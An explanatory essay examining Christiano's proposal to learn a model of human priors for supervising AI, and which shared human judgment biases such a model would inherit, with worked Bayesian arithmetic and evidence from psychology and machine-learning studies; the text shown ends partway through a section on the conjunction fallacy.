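# Which human reasoning biases would carry over into a learned model of human priors

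## What a learned model of human priors is

A learned model of human priors is a machine-learning model that imitates people's judgments of how plausible a hypothesis is before they see the relevant data. The idea comes from research on how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. A neural network usually predicts well on questions that resemble its training data. On other questions, its answers depend on tendencies of the network and its training procedure that nobody chose and few people would endorse. Some researchers would rather rely on human judgment for those questions. People would judge which general claims about the world are plausible, a model would learn to imitate their judgments, and a search would use the model to choose among explanations of the data. But people make systematic errors when they judge plausibility, and the model may learn those errors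 too.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The vocabulary comes from Bayesian statistics. For example, someone who moves to a new town might consider two hypotheses about the local bus: that it runs late on 20% of days, or that it runs late on 60%. Before ever taking the bus, the newcomer finds the first hypothesis more plausible and gives it a probability of 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the second. These are the newcomer's prior probabilities.

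The bus is then late three days in a row. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of what happened if that hypothesis is true. Assuming that, under each hypothesis, lateness on one day doesn't affect the next, the likelihood is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 for the first and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 for the second. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, giving 0.0064 and 0.0432, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The posterior probabilities, which are what the newcomer should believe after the three days, are about 0.13 and 0.87.

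On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes addition. Natural-log probabilities are measured in nats, and a difference of 1 nat is a factor of about 2.7. The second hypothesis starts 1.4 nats behind, gains 1.1 nats with each late bus, and finishes 1.9 nats ahead. Each new observation adds another term to this sum, which includes the prior only once.

### Christiano's proposal

In *Learning the prior* (2020), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers one set of questions with known answers, such as forecasting questions from the last few years, and another set that matters for planning, such as forecasts for the coming years. The standard approach is to fit a network to the first set and run it on the second. Christiano objects that this relies on a rather strange prior, which depends on details of the optimisation and is far from the beliefs of a person who had learned from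 all the data.

If the first set were small, a person could study it and then make the forecasts. If there were too many forecasts to make, the person could answer a random sample of them, and a network could learn to predict the person's answers to the rest. The network would then face only questions drawn from the same pool as its training examples, and the person would do the extrapolating from past to future. But nobody can read the first set if it holds billions of examples. Christiano proposes condensing its lessons into a hypothesis, Z, which is a few pages of background claims about how the world works. Z might include methods for extrapolating trends, general assumptions, and estimates of important quantities.

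1. People read a candidate Z and judge how plausible it is, without having seen the data. This is the prior judgment, Prior(Z).
2. People take Z as true, whatever they think of it, and judge how likely an answer y to a question x would then be. This is the prediction judgment, P(y|x,Z).
3. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, so that a computer can score many more candidates than people could read. The model of the prior judgments is the learned prior.
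4. A search looks for the Z that maximises

   log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y|x,Z),

   where the sum runs over all the question-and-answer pairs in the data. As the search moves to new candidates, the models train on fresh human judgments about them.
5. People receive the winning Z and use it to answer a sample of the new questions. A final model learns to answer the remainder as they would.

The expression in step 4 is Bayes' rule again, and *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an exposition from 2022, derives it. The posterior probability of Z is proportional to its prior times the probability of the whole data set given Z. If the data points are independent given Z, the probability of the data set is a product with one term per data point, and taking logarithms turns the whole expression into a sum. The scaling constant is the same for every Z, so the search can ignore it. This arrangement is attractive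 because nobody has to consider more than one data point at a time.

It is somewhat unclear whether the search returns beliefs with uncertainty attached or a single hypothesis. Christiano wanted Z to carry its own uncertainty, so that an entry might put a disease's reproduction number anywhere between 2 and 3. The first term of the objective would then measure how far the beliefs in Z depart from the prior. *Notes on Learning the Prior* expresses doubt that the search, as concretely described, could return anything except the single most probable hypothesis. In the bus example, a newcomer who keeps both hypotheses puts the chance of a late bus tomorrow at 0.55, and one who keeps only the more probable hypothesis puts it at 0.60. That gap is small, but when two hypotheses are almost equally probable, a search that returns only one lets a slight tilt in the prior decide which is kept and which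 is discarded entirely.

The first three steps do not reward accuracy about the world. In reply to readers, Christiano stressed that the model of the prediction judgments learns only to match what a person would say, so the only way to fit the data better is to put better claims into Z. This is deliberate, because Z stays readable if its only use is to help a person predict. It also means that training treats a person's mistaken judgments as correct targets.

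Biased predictions can do more damage than a biased prior, because their errors add up over the data set. If judges overrate a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor of a thousand, that adds 6.9 nats to its score, however large the data set. But suppose judges who take a true hypothesis as given are habitually too cautious, and assign 0.90 to correct answers where the hypothesis warrants 0.95. This lowers its score by only 0.054 nats per question, but by 54 nats over a thousand questions, and a rival hypothesis that does not trigger the same caution gains an advantage that hardly any prior could overturn. The search might partly compensate, since it favours any text with which people predict well, including one whose wording happens to offset their habits. Such a text would give the right answers on the old questions for somewhat wrong reasons, and it is unclear how well it would work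 on the new ones.

### Huskies on snow

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, calls a simplified version of it imitative generalisation. She explained it with an example in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). A company wants to label photographs of dogs by breed. Its contractors know roughly what dogs are but nothing about breeds, and their only reference is one set of labelled photographs. Every husky in that set happens to stand on snow, but some huskies in the unlabelled photographs stand on grass.

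Here Z is a guidebook for labelling. One candidate describes a husky as a big, fluffy, wolf-like dog. Another has the rule that any picture with a lot of snow is labelled "husky". Contractors label the training photographs equally well with either guidebook, so the sum over the data is the same for both. A neural network could learn either rule, and if it learns the second, it will fail on huskies photographed on grass. If the contractors are asked, before they see any labels, which guidebook is more reasonable, they favour the one that describes the dog.

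As an invented example, say the training set has 200 huskies, and people give the right label a probability of 0.95 each time with either guidebook. The data terms cancel, so if the contractors find the wolf-like description a thousand times more plausible, it wins by 6.9 nats, all of them from the prior. If the set also has three huskies on grass, to which readers of the snow guidebook assign a probability of only 0.05, those three photographs favour the wolf-like description by 8.8 nats. That would be enough for it to win even if the contractors had found the snow description a thousand times more plausible. So the human prior matters most where the data fail to discriminate between descriptions, which is also where the data can't correct an error in it.

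Barnes also uses the prior to reject the hypothesis of simply copying the output of some large neural network. This hypothesis would fit the training data extremely well, so only a low prior judgment prevents it from being selected. Accepting it would bring back the original problem of trusting a network on questions that nobody can check.

Barnes considered it unreasonable to ask people for Prior(Z) as a number, and proposed instead to show them two hypotheses, ask which is more plausible, and train the model on their choices. Christiano also thought a ratio between two priors might be easier to report than an absolute probability. Comparisons remove differences in how people use a numerical scale, but they don't correct an error that most judges share, because the majority then picks the wrong hypothesis. A common way to turn choices into scores is to take the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where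 p is the share of judges who prefer one option. If 95% prefer the wolf-like description, this method gives it a lead of 2.9 nats whether each judge thinks it slightly more plausible or overwhelmingly so, because the share of votes measures agreement and not the strength of preference, which the objective requires.

### What counts as a bias

The husky example depends on people leaning towards one hypothesis before they see any data, which machine learning researchers call an "inductive bias". Learning from any data set requires one. A judge with no preference between the two guidebooks would learn nothing about huskies on grass from the training photographs. Barnes made the same point about science, arguing that infinitely many theories fit any set of observations and that scientists choose the simple and elegant ones. The scheme is meant to capture useful inductive preferences of this sort.

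Psychologists use "bias" for errors, which they measure against two standards. One is coherence, the agreement of a person's probabilities with the rules of probability. Someone who gives 0.7 to the claim that the bus is usually late and 0.5 to the claim that it is not has made an error that anyone can detect without knowing anything about buses. The other standard is the facts. The newcomer's 0.8 and 0.2 are coherent, but they are badly off if most bus lines in such towns run late on 60% of days. Errors of this second kind are harder to establish, because a single false hypothesis does not show that giving it 0.8 was a mistake. An investigator has to collect many judgments and compare them with how often the hypotheses were true.

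The errors that matter most for a learned prior are those that judges tend to make in the same direction. Judges also disagree with one another, and with themselves from one day to the next, but this noise tends to cancel when the training data includes many judgments. A shared bias does not cancel, and the model cannot distinguish it from a sound inductive preference, because both appear in the data as a tendency to rate some hypotheses above others. A designer cannot always tell them apart by inspection either. For example, a judge who distrusts any guidebook that mentions the background will be right about huskies but wrong about seabirds, which birdwatchers identify partly by where they are.

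### The postponed assumption

Christiano's *Learning the prior* treats the human as an oracle for a reasonable prior in order to study the machine-learning difficulties. He did not claim that people are ideal judges, and he left relaxing the assumption for later, along with the similar problem in other work on learning from people. Later writing in the same line has mostly kept the idealisation. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* represents a person as a probability distribution over states of the world that updates exactly by Bayes' rule. Africa (2025), in *Thinking loosely on how different pictures of scalable oversight fit together*, describes human feedback as pushing a model towards the human prior, and assumes "for simplicity" that such a prior exists.

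A commenter on Barnes's written account of the scheme objected that people are really bad at assigning priors even to relatively simple statements, and that this is the main reason science is necessary. (Long texts that make many claims raise a further difficulty, to do with conjunctions.) Barnes agreed that people are not necessarily great at it, but replied that science mostly gathers more data and leaves the prior alone. Barnes added that nobody has access to a better prior than the best judgment of a person with plenty of assistance, and that if such people came to think the neural network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it.

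The first reply works where more data would separate the hypotheses, but the scheme is meant for cases like the husky, where the available data don't separate them. The second reply shows that the assisted human prior is the best one by people's own judgment. It would also be the best in fact if people could recognise when their own prior is the worse of the two, but a bias that nearly everyone shares is hard to recognise. The second reply still shifts the burden of proof to critics, who have to show that some particular bias survives the assistance.

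Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, said in *learning the smooth prior* that getting calibrated probabilities out of people "seems rough" even for a single statement, the simplest case. In the same exchange, Rohin Shah raised the possibility that a slightly wrong prior would not matter in practice. The arithmetic above suggests that this would be true only if the error were smaller than the margin by which the data favour the right hypothesis.

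Barnes had two main forms of assistance in mind, amplification and debate. Amplification splits a question into smaller ones, has copies or models of the judge answer them, and combines the answers. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and one might, for example, point to a passage in Z that should lower Z's prior. Aggregation, a third and much older remedy, needs no AI. Several people answer the same question, and someone averages, weights or counts their answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still lists breaking hard questions into easier ones among the few ways forward, on the grounds that human approval does not indicate correctness.

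### What researchers have built

Barnes described imitative generalisation as a research proposal, not yet an algorithm, and told AXRP that the group did not have "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work". Searching over long texts is hard, and much of what a network knows may not be expressible in words. In one variant, Z is a neural network with written annotations, and people would judge the plausibility of the two together. Christiano and Irving both came to expect that Z would have to resemble the network's own weights, which would make it hard for people to judge. *Notes on Learning the Prior* has a section headed "Is it time to give up?", and its author was unsure of the answer. No full implementation of the scheme appears to exist.

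Researchers have built several systems related to a learned model of human priors. In *Large Language Bayes* (2025), a language model supplies the prior weights over candidate statistical models, and Bayes' rule then reweights them by their fit to the data. Nobody asks people what they find plausible, so any human prior in the system comes indirectly, through the language model's training text. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes an attempt to measure the priors that such a model has learned. In one task, GPT-4 estimates a man's lifespan from his current age, and the experimenters then repeat the question with a new age drawn at random from between 1 and that estimate. If a learner follows Bayes' rule, the distribution of its estimates in such a chain converges to its prior. The experimenters could then compare the result with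 priors that earlier studies had obtained from people in the same way.

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) comes closest to Christiano's design. A language model proposes rules in plain English, such as "powers of two", to explain a few examples. A prior and a likelihood then weight the rules, and the weighted rules predict which new items belong with the examples. Ellis fitted the prior to human answers. In the larger of two experiments, these came from 1,596 people who had tried to learn 112 concepts about coloured shapes. The model accounted for 81% of the variance in responses not used to fit it. Fitting the prior was critical because an off-the-shelf language model's probabilities were highly sensitive to a rule's syntax and did not reflect its meaning.

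This still falls short of a learned prior in Christiano's sense. The hypotheses are one line long, and no participant judged how plausible a rule was. Ellis inferred the prior from the answers people gave after seeing examples. Because the prior is the most flexible part of the model, it may well absorb whatever Bayes' rule does not explain in those answers, including errors in how people handled the evidence. Ellis notes that the data probably contain memory and order effects, including anchoring, in which a starting point pulls later estimates toward it.

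The model reproduced human mistakes. When the correct rule was "the largest one, which is also blue", both people and the model seem to have learned "the largest blue one". Ellis also tried fitting the prior to correct answers instead of human ones. This made the model slightly more accurate than people but worse at matching their judgments.

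## What a model trained on human judgments copies

Ellis's model could learn the "largest blue one" mistake because many participants seem to have made it. If each of them had made a different mistake, their answers would have contained no common pattern to learn. So whether a learned prior copies a human error depends partly on how many judges make it, and partly on whether the designers train the model to match the average answer or the whole distribution of answers.

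### Four parts of a judgment

Suppose a judge reports how plausible a hypothesis is, as a log probability in nats. The report is a sum of four parts:

reported judgment = truth + shared bias + personal deviation + momentary noise

In this sum, the truth is the log probability that the background evidence warrants. Shared bias is the average answer of the whole pool of judges minus the truth. Personal deviation is this judge's typical answer about this hypothesis minus the pool's average. Momentary noise is today's answer, which might come after a bad night's sleep or a long run of similar questions, minus the judge's typical answer.

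For example, a hypothesis might warrant −6 nats, or about 1 in 400. The judges in the pool answer −5 on average. One rather trusting judge typically says −3.5 but today says −4. The shared bias is +1, this judge's personal deviation is +1.5, and today's noise is −0.5.

A model that minimises squared error on many such reports does best by predicting their average, which is −5 in the example. More reports from the same pool bring the model closer to −5, not to −6. The designers don't need many reports on each hypothesis, because a model that treats similar hypotheses alike also averages across them. But if they train it on only one judge, it converges on −3.5 and copies that judge's personal deviation too.

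Whether a bias is shared depends on who the judges are. If every judge is an economist, a conviction peculiar to economists is a shared bias, and the model copies it in full. In a broader pool of judges, the same conviction would be mostly personal deviation, and averaging the judgments would dilute it.

Language models usually learn instead to give each possible answer the probability with which it occurs in the data. They therefore reproduce the whole spread of judgments, and a sample from such a model resembles the answer of a random judge on a random day. Suppose the shared bias is 1 nat, and the standard deviation is 1.5 nats for personal deviations and 1 nat for momentary noise. A single judge's mean squared error is then 1 + 2.25 + 1 = 4.25. A sample from a model that has learned the spread perfectly has the same error, while a model of the average has an error of 1. Designers can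 remove the copied noise by averaging many samples, which reduces the error from 4.25 to about 1. The remaining error comes from the shared bias, and they can't remove it by processing the samples.

Noise causes more trouble if judges only choose between two hypotheses, as Barnes proposed. Suppose the better hypothesis should lead by 3 nats and the judges have no shared bias. If the noise in their comparisons has a standard deviation of 3 nats, 84% of them choose the better hypothesis, and the log-odds of the vote are 1.7. If the standard deviation is 1.5 nats, 98% choose it and the log-odds are 3.8. The better hypothesis wins either way, but the noise changes the size of its lead, which the search weighs against the data. Designers would need a way to fix the scale, such as including pairs of hypotheses whose odds they already know.

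### Linear models of judges

Psychologists were building models of human judges half a century before Christiano's proposal. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether such a model could be more accurate than the person it imitates. He used ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinicians. Each clinician had rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, 861 psychiatric patients seemed, based on each patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduces that clinician's ratings. He fitted the regression without using the patients' diagnoses, then compared both the clinician's ratings and the regression's predictions with those diagnoses.

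The regression was more accurate than the clinician it modeled in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the regressions to only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. This is because a clinician's judgment varies from day to day, while a formula applies the same weights every time. The formula loses any valid insight that a weighted sum can't express, but in this task the loss was smaller than the gain from consistency.

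| Predictor | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Individual clinician (average) | 0.28 |
| Model of an individual clinician (average) | 0.31 |
| Mean rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Model of the mean rating | 0.33 |
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

Modelling did not improve on the mean rating, presumably because averaging over 29 people had already removed most of the noise. But noise can't explain the difference between 0.33 and 0.46, because both figures come from weighted sums of the same 11 scores and only the weights differ.

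Goldberg's figures also indicate that the clinicians shared most of their misweighting. The accuracy of a linear model of a judge equals G × R, where R is the accuracy of the best linear formula, here 0.46, and G is the correlation between the predictions of the judge's formula and those of the best one. For individual clinicians, G averaged 0.68. If they had misjudged the weights in unrelated ways, averaging 29 of them would have raised G to about 0.98, but it rose only to 0.72. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about what a piece of information is worth, a model of their judgments will misuse it too.

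The model of one clinician reached 0.43, close to the best formula, but Goldberg could identify this clinician only by looking at the diagnoses. Clinicians' consistency was unrelated to their accuracy. Models of clinicians who agreed with the group were about as good as the group's mean rating, while models of those who disagreed were either much better or much worse. A designer without ground truth who gives less weight to dissenting judges may therefore be discounting the best ones.

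Later reviews confirmed that models of judges tend to be more accurate than the judges. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the correct answers, and linear models of the same people correlated 0.64. The gain was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. It was 0.10 when experimenters gave people the relevant facts, and 0.05 when people had to work them out. The gain was largest where outcomes were predictable and people were inconsistent. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that experts use information in ways that a weighted sum can't capture, so a linear model of an expert loses knowledge along with noise.

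After allowing for differences between the tasks, they found that experts applied their own formulas more consistently than novices did, but the experts' formulas were no closer to the right one. If the same holds for judgments about hypotheses, hiring experts as judges for a learned prior would reduce noise more than it reduces shared bias.

In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) found no clear evidence that a judge's level of expertise affects how much a model gains. They restricted their analysis to 35 studies that resembled real decisions and gave judges no feedback. Models again did better than the judges overall, but results varied widely between tasks. The model showed a loss of 0.19 for a few students who estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests, and a gain of 0.73 for students who predicted other students' attitudes from interviews.

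Judges' weights can be poor even when a model applies them consistently. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* gives an example from graduate admissions. An admissions committee's judgments correlated 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and a measure of selectivity correlated 0.48 with those ratings. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a gain of 0.06 for a linear model of what appears to be the same committee, which would put the model at about 0.25. Removing the noise from the committee's judgments therefore helped much less than replacing its weights with equal ones.

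A learned prior might gain even less than these linear models did. Fitting a weighted sum of a few numbers discards most of a judge's odder habits, because the sum cannot represent them. A large neural network can represent nearly any regularity in the judgments, including a tendency to go wrong only when two features of a hypothesis occur together.

### When a model outperforms everyone it imitates

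A linear model that beats one clinician may still do worse than another clinician. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study when a model can outperform all of the people in its training data, which they call "transcendence".

They first prove that the model can't outscore the best expert if each expert is equally likely to answer any given question and the model simply reproduces the spread of answers. Such a model behaves like an expert picked at random, so its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its more probable answers, makes a higher score possible. With a temperature near zero, the model almost always gives the most probable answer, which amounts to holding a vote among the experts.

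Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small language models on transcripts of human Lichess games, leaving out players above a rating cap. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. Compared with ordinary sampling, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often choose reasonable moves and then blunder at a critical point. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move is still a good one.

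The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training data were not diverse enough, and they found less variety in the moves these players chose in common positions. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy version of one rated 2000. Of the four parts of a judgment, shared error would then account for most of the difference between 1500 and 2000. Players rated 1500 would miss the same things, so a vote among them would not correct the error.

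Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a vote of this kind works as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated. They simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world, each knowing a random 20% of the facts and holding false beliefs about the rest. After training on the writings of 100 such experts, GPT-2, an early language model, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near that of a single expert.

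The right answer can win a vote even when 80% of the voters are wrong. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer, and the other 80 split among many wrong answers that get only a few votes each. The errors are spread out this way because the simulation draws each false belief at random. If 30 of the experts shared a misconception, that misconception would win by 30 votes to 20, and the model would output it every time.

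A majority vote can make a shared error worse. If 60% of judges prefer the wrong one of two hypotheses, a model that reproduces the spread of their judgments chooses it 60% of the time. At low temperature, the model always chooses the wrong one. A designer who lowers the temperature to remove noise is therefore relying on the majority to be right on the questions that matter.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often have the same misconceptions, and they examine a route to transcendence that does not need uncorrelated errors. A model can do well if people write more about what they know than about what they don't, because most of its training text on a subject then comes from people who understand it. This may partly explain how much accurate information language models learn from ordinary text. Christiano's scheme would not automatically benefit, because the designers decide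 which hypotheses each judge sees, and the judges have to answer. Letting judges skip questions they don't know enough to answer might recover some of the benefit, if they can recognize those questions.

### Models trained on human choices

Ellis's fitted prior resembles Goldberg's regressions. A small language model turns each rule into a list of 384 numbers, and the log prior is a weighted sum of them. Ellis chose the weights so that the model's predictions matched the share of people who thought an item belonged to the concept, which is an average over participants. In the experiment with coloured shapes, Ellis also included a separate noise parameter. The model assumes that people follow the rule they have in mind most of the time and otherwise answer at random. Random answering can explain occasional slips but not a mistake that most people make, so such a mistake tends to end up in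 the prior.

The largest model of this kind, Centaur, covers many more tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, which contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. This training taught it only to predict the participants' responses. Centaur assigned a geometric mean probability of 0.64 to the choices made by people whose data it had not seen, compared with 0.56 for Llama without the extra training and 0.57 for models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks.

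Centaur copies the variation among people as well as their average behavior. In one game with two successive choices, some people repeat whatever has earned a reward, while others plan ahead using what they know of the game's structure. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, some runs resembled the first group, some the second, and some a mixture. This variation is useful to a psychologist who wants simulated participants, but a single sample from a learned prior would contain one simulated person's quirks, so designers should average over many samples.

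Several groups dispute how human-like Centaur is. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish between predicting a person's next choice from their earlier choices and producing a whole series of choices unaided. A crude model that always expects people to repeat their last choice can do quite well at prediction, because people often repeat their choices. In one test, one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap after 50 rounds. People notice and switch. Centaur predicted simulated players in this game better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. It also failed to reproduce typical human patterns in a second gambling task, where Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration, and it made far more errors than people in a card-sorting test.

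Orr, Cranford and colleagues object in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur could probably fit any behaviour with some statistical regularity, whether or not a human mind could produce it. For instance, it could learn from invented data in which memories grow clearer with time, which a theory of the mind should rule out. For a learned prior, this flexibility means that the model will learn whichever regularities the judges supply, because nothing in the architecture makes sound judgments easier to learn than unsound ones.

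In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other recent language models a description of the two-choice game but no training on it. Those models matched people's choices about as well as Binz and colleagues had reported for Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. The result covers only one game, but it makes it less clear how much training on human choices contributed to Centaur's performance. It suggests that general-purpose models may already have learned some human tendencies from ordinary text, before anyone trains them on experimental data.

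Much of the dispute is about whether Centaur explains human thought, but a learned prior only needs to predict what people would say about a hypothesis. The failures that Namazova and colleagues found would still matter if designers used such a model in place of people over many steps. In amplification, for instance, its earlier answers would feed into later ones, and there would be no real person's answers to correct it, as in the game that Centaur played by itself.

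### Biases that come from pretraining

If designers build a learned prior by training an existing language model on plausibility judgments, the prior picks up human bias from the model's pretraining as well as from the judges. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns from an enormous amount of human text.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the two sources. They measured 32 biases by giving models pairs of prompts that differ only in an element known to sway people. For anchoring, one prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should exceed 74%. The bias score is the difference between the answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model errs in the direction expected of people.

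Itzhak and colleagues trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data, which are examples that teach a model to follow requests. Each model was therefore also trained on the set its developers had not used. The researchers repeated every combination three times with different random seeds. If biases came from the instruction data, models trained on the same set should have similar patterns of bias. If biases came from pretraining, each model should have similar patterns whichever set it was trained on.

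The bias patterns mostly stayed with the original model. The silhouette score, a measure of how well a grouping fits the data, was 0.104 when the researchers grouped models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data, and 0.014 at random. Itzhak and colleagues chose the two models partly because they showed certain biases in opposite directions, and most of the models kept their original direction after the swap. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained showed the same pattern.

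These results are suggestive, but they have several limitations. A silhouette score can go up to 1, so 0.104 is a weak grouping in absolute terms. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining data, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Both models are also small and old by current standards. Perhaps most importantly, neither instruction dataset was designed to change how the models judge plausibility. Training on hundreds of thousands of plausibility judgments might well do more to override the effects of pretraining.

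No training set can cover every kind of hypothesis that a search might propose. Where human judgments are sparse, the model has to rely on what it learned earlier. Its output will then contain an error that did not come from the judges, in addition to the bias they share.

### Errors that enter once and errors that recur

An error in the prior enters a hypothesis's score once, while errors in the prediction judgments add up over the data. To see how the two trade off, take a true hypothesis and a false rival that are equally plausible on the background evidence. Three quantities determine which one wins:

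- B is the number of nats by which the learned prior overrates the rival relative to the true hypothesis.
- k is the average number of nats per data point by which the data would favour the true hypothesis if people's prediction judgments were accurate.
- c is the average number of nats per data point by which errors in the prediction judgments favour the rival.

After n data points, the true hypothesis leads by

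n(k − c) − B.

If the prediction judgments are accurate, c is zero, and the true hypothesis wins once n is larger than B/k. With k at 0.05 nats, a prior that overrates the rival by a factor of a thousand (6.9 nats) takes about 138 data points to correct. A moderate bias in the prediction judgments, with c at 0.03, raises that number to about 345. But if c is larger than k, even a perfect prior can only delay the rival's win, because each new data point favors the rival. Collecting more data, which usually corrects a bad prior, then makes the error worse.

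The average k covers the entire data set, but data points on which both hypotheses make the same prediction contribute nothing to it. If every husky in the photographs stands on snow, k is zero, so the choice between the two guidebooks depends only on the prior.

An error can change how two hypotheses rank only if it affects them differently. If people overrate every hypothesis by 2 nats, the ranking stays the same. Caution in the prediction judgments doesn't change the ranking either, as long as people are equally cautious under every hypothesis.

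Errors that vary independently across data points do less harm than systematic ones because they partly cancel. If independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per data point, their sum over a thousand data points has a standard deviation of about 16 nats. A true advantage of 0.05 nats per data point adds up to 50 nats over the same data, but a systematic error of the same size in the opposite direction would cancel it entirely.

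### Why search favours overrated hypotheses

So far the comparison has been between two hypotheses chosen in advance. A search scores many hypotheses and keeps the highest-scoring one, so it is more likely to select hypotheses that the learned prior happens to overrate.

Suppose a search considers a million candidates that are actually equally plausible and fit the data equally well. The learned prior's errors in log probability are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 nat. The search will pick the candidate with the largest positive error, which is expected to be about 4.9 nats. That candidate therefore looks about 130 times more plausible than it is, even though the prior doesn't overrate hypotheses on average.

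The size of the errors matters much more than the size of the search. With errors of 1 nat, the expected undeserved gain is 3.2 nats for the winner among a thousand candidates and 6.1 for the winner among a billion. The gain is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so errors of 2 nats would give the winner among a million candidates an undeserved 9.7 nats, a factor of more than 15,000. Halving the errors from 1 nat to 0.5 reduces the gain about as much as cutting the search from a million candidates to fewer than a hundred.

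The problem is milder in practice because real candidates differ in how plausible they are. If their true plausibility varies with the same standard deviation as the errors, 1 nat, then the highest-scoring of a million candidates appears to be 6.9 nats above the average. About half of that lead is real and half is error.

The assumption of independent errors could be wrong in either direction. Near-copies of the same text will have nearly the same error, so a million candidates may behave like a much smaller number. But a search that improves its candidates step by step does not draw them at random. If judges overrate hypotheses that sound technical, for example, the search can make a text more and more technical until it is far beyond anything in the training data, and its error may be much larger than any in a random sample.

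Selection also favors hypotheses whose prediction judgments err in their favor. If these errors are independent, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 nats per data point, their sum over 10,000 data points has a standard deviation of 5 nats, and the candidate with the most favorable errors out of a million gains about 24 nats. This would not be enough to save a hypothesis that the data clearly contradict, but it could easily decide between hypotheses that the data barely separate.

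The fresh human judgments in Christiano's scheme are a partial remedy. If a candidate is overrated because of the model's own mistake or the quirks of a few early judges, fresh judges will usually rate it lower, and the model can learn from the correction. But if people in general overrate a certain kind of candidate, fresh judges will confirm the high rating, so the process still favors hypotheses that appeal to shared biases.

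### Questions to ask of each bias

Whether a particular human bias would damage a learned prior depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Is the bias shared? An experiment that reports only an average effect does not fully settle this. A few people may have made a large error, or nearly everyone a small one. A model of the average copies the shift in both cases, but a majority vote would remove the first and keep the second.

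2. Does it affect the prior judgment, the prediction judgment, or both? Someone who dislikes a hypothesis may find it implausible beforehand, and may also hold back from its consequences when asked to take it as true. The first error enters the score once, and the second can recur with every data point.

3. Does search enlarge it? This depends on whether the bias responds to something that the search can change, such as the wording or length of a text. An error that comes from a judge's mood gives the search nothing to work with once the model has averaged over many judges.

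4. Can a check without ground truth detect it? Designers can ask about a hypothesis and its negation, or present the same content in two wordings, and see whether the answers agree. These checks detect incoherence. They can't detect an error that is coherent and that everyone shares, like the bus newcomer's 0.8 and 0.2 in a world where most buses run late.

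## The conjunction fallacy and long hypotheses

The probability that claims A and B are both true, P(A and B), can't exceed the probability that A is true, P(A), because A is true whenever both are. This is the conjunction rule, and it applies whether or not the claims are related. Someone who rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone commits the conjunction fallacy. Checking for this error requires no ground truth.

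The hypothesis Z in Christiano's scheme is a long string of claims joined by "and". Adding a claim can't raise its probability. If people find a text more plausible as it gains detail, a model of their judgments will also rate it higher, and a search for Z can keep adding detail to raise the rating.

### Linda, the physicians and the forecasters

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) provides the best-known evidence. One of its problems describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about Linda by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of 88 students with no background in statistics,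 89% ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable. So did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science, who had taken advanced courses in probability.

In a second version, each person ranked only one of the two statements, bank teller or feminist bank teller, among the same five filler statements. Untrained students gave the feminist bank teller an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. This version is closer to what judges for a learned prior would do, because they would rarely see two hypotheses that differ by a single added claim.

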